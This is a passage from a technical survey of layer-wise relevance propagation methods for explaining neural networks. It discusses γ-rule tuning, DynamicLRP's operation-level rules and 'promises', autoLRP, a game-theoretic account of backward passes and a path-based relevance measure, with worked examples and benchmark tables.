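The γ-rule has a separate setting for each layer, and Pahde and colleagues note that the choice of settings can strongly affect the measured quality of an explanation. Testing every combination is impractical because even the image classifier VGG-13, which has 13 layers with weights, would have about 1.2 billion combinations with five values per layer.

Pahde and colleagues also used the tests they developed for canonization to search for good settings. Besides faithfulness and localisation, the tests measure three properties. Robustness is high if a small change to the input barely changes the explanation. Complexity is low if a few inputs hold most of the relevance. Randomisation tests check that the explanation changes when someone scrambles part of the model or asks about a different class. These aims partly conflict. For example, a heatmap that never changed would be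 perfectly robust but would fail every randomisation test. The best settings therefore depend on which measure the search optimises.

The two-layer network from the first section shows the conflict on a small scale. Its score is 5, and the leave-one-out scores are 8 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$.

| γ | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Share of absolute relevance on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
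| 0 (LRP-0) | 10 | −5 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 8.09 | −3.09 | 72% |
| 1 | 6.46 | −1.46 | 82% |
| Very large (z+-rule) | 5 | 0 | 100% |

A removal test can't distinguish between these settings because they all rank $x_1$ first. The z+-rule does best on a complexity measure because it assigns all the relevance to one input. The setting γ = 0.25 agrees best with the leave-one-out scores. The match is very close here but may not be in another network.

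*Playing the Network Backward* reports a much larger search, which scored 2,021 configurations of various methods on 50 images. It chose the best configuration of each method twice, once for localisation and once for faithfulness. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the configurations chosen for localisation used γ = 2 for the plain γ-rule and γ = 0.05 in AttnLRP's linear layers. Both configurations placed 64.4% of the relevance on the object. A good γ therefore depends on the other rules in use as well as on the model, so copying settings from an earlier paper is of limited use.

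### Rules for operations instead of modules

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025) tried to remove the need to write rules for each new module. Their program, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to individual tensor operations, such as adding or multiplying two arrays of numbers. Developers build most modules from the same small set of operations, so once each operation has a rule, a new module should need no code of its own.

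DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations. Many of them only reshape or select parts of an array, while a few, such as softmax, GELU and layer normalisation, are almost whole modules. The program runs the model normally, then follows PyTorch's differentiation graph from the output back to the input. It processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result. A plain + is a node in this graph, so users don't have to replace it with a module as they do in Captum.

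DynamicLRP still relies on rules built by experts. It uses the ε- and γ-rules for linear layers and builds on AttnLRP's rules for matrix products and the softmax. For an addition, it splits relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute values, as Otsuki and colleagues did at skip connections.

This rule needs the values of the two terms. PyTorch doesn't keep them because it can differentiate a sum without them, so DynamicLRP has to recover them. Versions of LRP that pass a modified gradient instead of relevance, such as the faster version of LXT, don't need stored values for the signed split.

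It does so with what Lee and colleagues call a promise, a placeholder for relevance that the program can't calculate yet. The promise has one branch for each missing value. Each branch follows the graph down to an operation whose output is available, recording every operation it passes. The program then reruns the recorded operations forwards to reconstruct the missing value, divides the relevance, and applies the recorded propagation rules to bring each share down to where the branch stopped.

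### One residual addition, step by step

Suppose a ReLU outputs 3 at the start of a residual block. On the main path, a linear layer multiplies this by 1/3 to give 1, which a second ReLU leaves unchanged. The skip path only reshapes the 3. The addition at the end outputs 4 and receives a relevance of 4. Each ReLU stores its output, but the reshape and the addition store nothing.

1. DynamicLRP creates a promise at the addition, with one branch for the main path and one for the skip path.
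2. The main branch reaches the second ReLU and retrieves the 1. The program can't send relevance through this ReLU yet, because the other term of the sum is still missing, so it puts the ReLU on hold.
3. The skip branch records the reshape and arrives at the first ReLU, which holds the missing 3. But this ReLU also fed the linear layer on the main path, and the program may not process it until that layer's relevance has arrived.

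The program is now stuck. The first ReLU can't proceed without the linear layer, the linear layer can't proceed without the second ReLU, and the second ReLU can't proceed without the addition, which needs the value at the first ReLU. Lee and colleagues call this a promise deadlock. Any residual block can cause one, since its two paths start from the same activations.

They resolve it by looking up values separately from passing on relevance. A special branch, called a pre-promise, reads the 3 from the first ReLU before the program processes that layer, but passes no relevance. The addition now has both values and sends 3 units of relevance down the skip path and 1 down the main path. The 3 stays at the first ReLU while the second ReLU and the linear layer pass on the 1. When the 1 arrives, the first ReLU has all 4 units, and the program continues.

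If a branch reaches another addition before it reaches a stored value, DynamicLRP creates a second promise inside the first and resolves the inner one first. The graph of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 transformer layers, has 1,465 operations and requires 243 promises. DynamicLRP saves the paths from the first run, so later runs on the same model can skip the search.

Lee and colleagues proved that DynamicLRP's running time grows with the size of the graph in the same way as that of an ordinary backward pass. In practice, it was slower than Zennit on VGG16 (22 images per second against 29) and faster than AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 (9.7 against 6.0). On both models, it used about 1.6 times as much memory as the other method.

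Alasad's *autoLRP* (2026) also works at the level of operations but does not need promises. Before the forward pass, it replaces a handful of operations with versions that save the values its rules require. The user wraps the input, runs the model and calls one function on the chosen logit.

### Coverage and faithfulness

DynamicLRP has a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, or 99.99%, according to the February 2026 version of the paper. The models include ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2, GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba. The counts for the individual models add up to 30,865, but the percentage is the same. The one operation without a rule is in the speech model wav2vec 2.0 and only combines stored weights, so it shouldn't affect the relevance of the input.

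The faithfulness tests covered five of these models, plus BERT. Lee and colleagues replaced pixels or patches in images with blurred ones, masked text one token at a time, and measured the area between the two perturbation curves. For question answering, they measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Model and data | Integrated gradients | Zennit or AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
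|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNette | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IMDB | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, SQuAD v2 | 0.438 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD v2 | 0.353 | | 0.937 |
| Flan-T5-large, SQuAD v2 | 0.798 | | 0.951 |

DynamicLRP did better than the specialised software on VGG16 and BERT, equally well on the vision transformer and clearly worse on Llama. The abstract's claim that it "matches or surpasses specialised implementations" is therefore too strong. The lead on VGG16 is also small, and it comes from identifying unimportant pixels. When the pixels ranked most relevant were removed first, Zennit's ranking lowered the score slightly more than DynamicLRP's.

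The high scores for question answering are less impressive than they look. These models score each token as a possible start or end of the answer, using the last layer's output at that token's position. Skip connections lead straight back from there to the same token in the input. An explanation that mostly followed them would do well on this test, even if it missed the words that led the model to that answer. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the test score depends partly on how often the model is right.

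The proposed explanation for the Llama results is that DynamicLRP spreads relevance over many influential tokens, while AttnLRP produces sharper peaks, which score better on ranking tests. But these tests use only the order of the tokens, so DynamicLRP must have ordered them less well than AttnLRP did.

Two differences in the rules could be responsible. AttnLRP splits relevance at residual additions in proportion to signed contributions, whereas DynamicLRP uses their absolute values. Lee and colleagues also used the γ-rule with γ = 1 in Llama's linear layers, although Achtibat and colleagues had found the ε-rule sufficient for language models. No experiment isolates either difference. Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.001 rather than 1 for question answering, so the second drawback of expert rules remains in full.

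### Why a rule for every operation isn't enough

A program with complete coverage can produce a heatmap without stopping, but the heatmap may still be wrong. Gradient × input has always had complete coverage, because PyTorch can differentiate every operation in these models, but it gave some of the worst explanations in the tests on transformers and Mamba.

In the Mamba experiments, faithfulness scores fell sharply without the repair for the state-space layer, even though every operation still had a rule. DynamicLRP covers all 3,421 operations of Mamba-130M, but Lee and colleagues report no faithfulness score for that model. LXT lists its support for Qwen 3 as experimental because relevance is skewed towards the first token. DynamicLRP covers all 2,590 operations of Qwen 3, but full coverage doesn't establish whether it has the same problem.

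A deeper difficulty is that the right rule for an operation can depend on its purpose. Experts have chosen different rules for multiplication in attention, in gates and in normalisation. LSTMs did best when the signal received all the relevance, while Mamba's output gate did best with an equal split. In RMSNorm, each activation keeps the relevance of its own output and the scaling factor gets none.

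Llama's code computes RMSNorm in elementary steps: it squares the activations, averages the squares, takes the inverse square root and multiplies the activations by the result. Suppose the activations are 3 and 1, and the second output has a relevance of 4. The usual rule for RMSNorm assigns all 4 to the second activation. A program that applied the equal split to every multiplication would assign it only 2 and send the other 2 to the scaling factor. If the scaling factor's share were then divided in proportion to the squared activations, 9 and 1, the totals would be 1.8 for the first activation and 2.2 for the second. The first activation would receive positive relevance for the second output, although its only effect on that output is to shrink it.

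*autoLRP* deals with this by examining the graph before it assigns rules. It labels operations with facts about their roles, such as which factor of an attention product contains the softmax weights, so a rule can apply to a label instead of to every operation of that type. This makes the rules more precise, but someone has to write the code that recognises each role. Users still have to choose between ready-made settings for AttnLRP and CP-LRP, and neither has consistently done better in comparisons. Unlike Zennit, *autoLRP* raises an error if no rule applies to an operation, so users can see where coverage is missing.

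### The backward pass as a game

Other researchers have looked for a theory that covers many rules at once. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the backward pass as a game between two players, extending an earlier result that a ReLU network's output is the value of such a game. Play starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time until it reaches an input or a player stops. The paper defines two versions of the game, one yielding the gradient and the other the αβ-rule.

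In the Stopping Game, which yields the gradient, a player continues at an active ReLU and stops at an inactive one. Chance picks the next neuron with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of the weights, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each path is multiplied by the sum of these absolute values at every neuron along it, to undo the conversion of weights into probabilities.

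The two-layer network has $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$, $h_2 = -x_1 + 3x_2$ and $f = 2h_1 - h_2$, and both hidden neurons are active. The absolute values of the incoming weights sum to 3 at the output, 3 at $h_1$ and 4 at $h_2$.

| Path from the output | Probability | Factor | Product | Player at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$, then $x_1$ | 4/9 | 9 | 4 | First |
| $h_1$, then $x_2$ | 2/9 | 9 | 2 | Second |
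| $h_2$, then $x_1$ | 1/12 | 12 | 1 | First |
| $h_2$, then $x_2$ | 1/4 | 12 | 3 | Second |

The path through $h_2$ to $x_1$ crosses two negative weights, so the turn returns to the first player. Subtracting the second player's total from the first player's gives 5 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$, which are the slopes of $f$. The paper proves that this works for every ReLU network.

In the Routing Game, the players choose the route themselves and get a bonus for not always choosing the same one. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls the size of the bonus. Among contributions of the same sign, the best strategy is to choose each route with a probability proportional to

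$$(\text{contribution})^{1/\tau}.$$

For contributions of 3 and 1, τ = 1 gives probabilities of 75% and 25%, the same proportions as LRP. τ = 0.5 gives 90% and 10%, and τ = 2 gives 63% and 37%. The paper proves that in ReLU networks, the game at τ = 1 reproduces every setting of the αβ-rule.

The proofs do not extend to attention as it actually works. The game takes the attention weights as given and follows relevance only through the values, as CP-LRP does. It also treats the layer normalisation statistics and the GELU gates as constants. These choices come from earlier hand-built rules, not from the theory, and the paper acknowledges that an architecture doesn't determine a unique game.

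The practical benefit is new settings such as τ. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 on 565 test images, with settings chosen for localisation. Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Relevance on the object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-rule, γ = 2 | 64.4% | 6.64 | 0.300 |
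| AttnLRP | 64.4% | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Routing Game, τ = 1 | 50.9% | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 71.1% | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| Routing Game, tuned, averaged over 50 altered images | 69.8% | 7.80 | 0.441 |

The version that exactly matches the αβ-rule localised the object much worse than AttnLRP. The tuned version localised it better than AttnLRP by using τ = 0.4 and giving less weight to tokens whose attention scores were sensitive to noise. The theory suggested these changes, but the right values had to be found by search, and the changes made the map less faithful and less robust. Tuning for faithfulness instead improved the pixel-flipping score from 7.48 to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's.

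The tuned settings transferred reasonably well. On Pascal VOC, the method placed 45.9% of the relevance on the object without further tuning, while the best competing method reached 41.3% after a new search. It also localised better on VGG-16 (68.5% against 61.3%) and slightly better on ResNet-50 (71.9% against 71.1%). LRP's existing rules remained better at pixel flipping on both networks.

The paper also includes a randomisation test that resets the layers of ViT-B/16 one after another, starting from the output. As the model loses what it learned, its heatmap should become less like the original. For the game at τ = 1, the rank correlation with the original heatmap was still 0.454 after all layers had been reset, the highest of any method tested. This version's heatmaps therefore reflect the architecture and the image as well as the learned weights, which may also help explain why it was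 so insensitive to noise.

*Playing the Network Backward* argues that the heatmap hides a real change. It compared the probabilities of whole paths through the network and found that they differed sharply as soon as the first layer was reset. This could be a useful way to compare calculations inside a network, but it doesn't help someone who has only the heatmap.

### Relevance as a measure on paths

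Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, also start from paths but treat them like outcomes in probability theory. They call a path with one neuron from each layer a walk. The relevances of all walks sum to 1, and the relevance of any set of walks is the sum of the relevances of the walks in it. Unlike probabilities, relevances can be negative.

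A walk's relevance is the product of the shares that the propagation rules assign along it:

$$R(n_0,\dots,n_L) = R(n_L)\prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1}\mid n_l).$$

Here $R(n_{l-1}\mid n_l)$ is the share of neuron $n_l$'s relevance that goes to neuron $n_{l-1}$ in the layer below. In the two-layer network under LRP-0, the output's relevance is split into shares of 1.2 for $h_1$ and −0.2 for $h_2$. Multiplying these by the next layer's shares gives a value for each of the four walks.

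| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $x_1$ | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| From $x_2$ | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Sum | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying the row sums by the score of 5 gives the ordinary relevances of 10 and −5. The individual entries contain more information. For instance, $h_2$ has negative relevance overall, but the walk from $x_1$ through $h_2$ is positive because $x_1$ suppresses a neuron that would have lowered the score.

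Several existing methods are then different sums over the same table. Standard LRP adds up all walks that start at a given input. Concept relevance propagation, which explains what a hidden neuron contributes, adds up only those that also pass through that neuron. Xiong and colleagues prove that a single backward pass can calculate any such sum without listing the walks, of which even their small digit classifier has about 25.7 million for each output.

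Their main tests concern interactions between neurons in different layers. For a set $A$ of neurons in one layer and a set $B$ in another, they measured

$$f(x) - f(x\setminus A) - f(x\setminus B) + f(x\setminus A\cup B),$$

where $x\setminus A$ means that the neurons in $A$ are switched off. The result is zero if the two sets have separate, additive effects. The table shows the correlation of this quantity with each method's scores.

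| Method | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG16, channels | VGG16, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of separate LRP relevances | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Effect of removing both sets | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |

Joint relevance was best in all four cases, but the comparison somewhat favoured it because the other methods measure the total importance of the neurons, not their interaction. Xiong and colleagues say they knew of no existing method for the same task. The lead was also small for the VGG16 clusters, which group positions with similar activations.

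Another experiment used a recurrent network that reads 100 inputs, of which only the 80th matters. The normalised measure gave this input the most relevance, while an unnormalised version gave far too much to the early inputs. This is a weak test of the theory, because the unnormalised version used the αβ-rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which violates the usual condition α − β = 1. This setting can multiply the relevance by 1.5 at every step, or by about 100 trillion over 80 steps. An ordinary LRP rule would have prevented most of this growth.

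Xiong and colleagues say the framework applies to any architecture, but they tested it only on the digit classifier, VGG16 and this recurrent network, none of which has skip connections, layer normalisation or attention. A network with skip connections first needs extra neurons that carry the skipped values through each layer in between. For multiplications, the user sets coefficients that determine how much relevance each factor gets. The paper gives signal-take-all as an example.

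The theory also requires the contributions to each neuron to have a positive sum. Under LRP-0, the residual additions in ConvNeXt violate this condition whenever both paths are negative. Where the condition holds, any shares the chosen rule produces satisfy the theory, much as they satisfied Gibaru and Nyiri's theorem about conserving the score. This includes the shares of 50 and −49 that LRP-0 gives when two paths nearly cancel, because they sum to 1.
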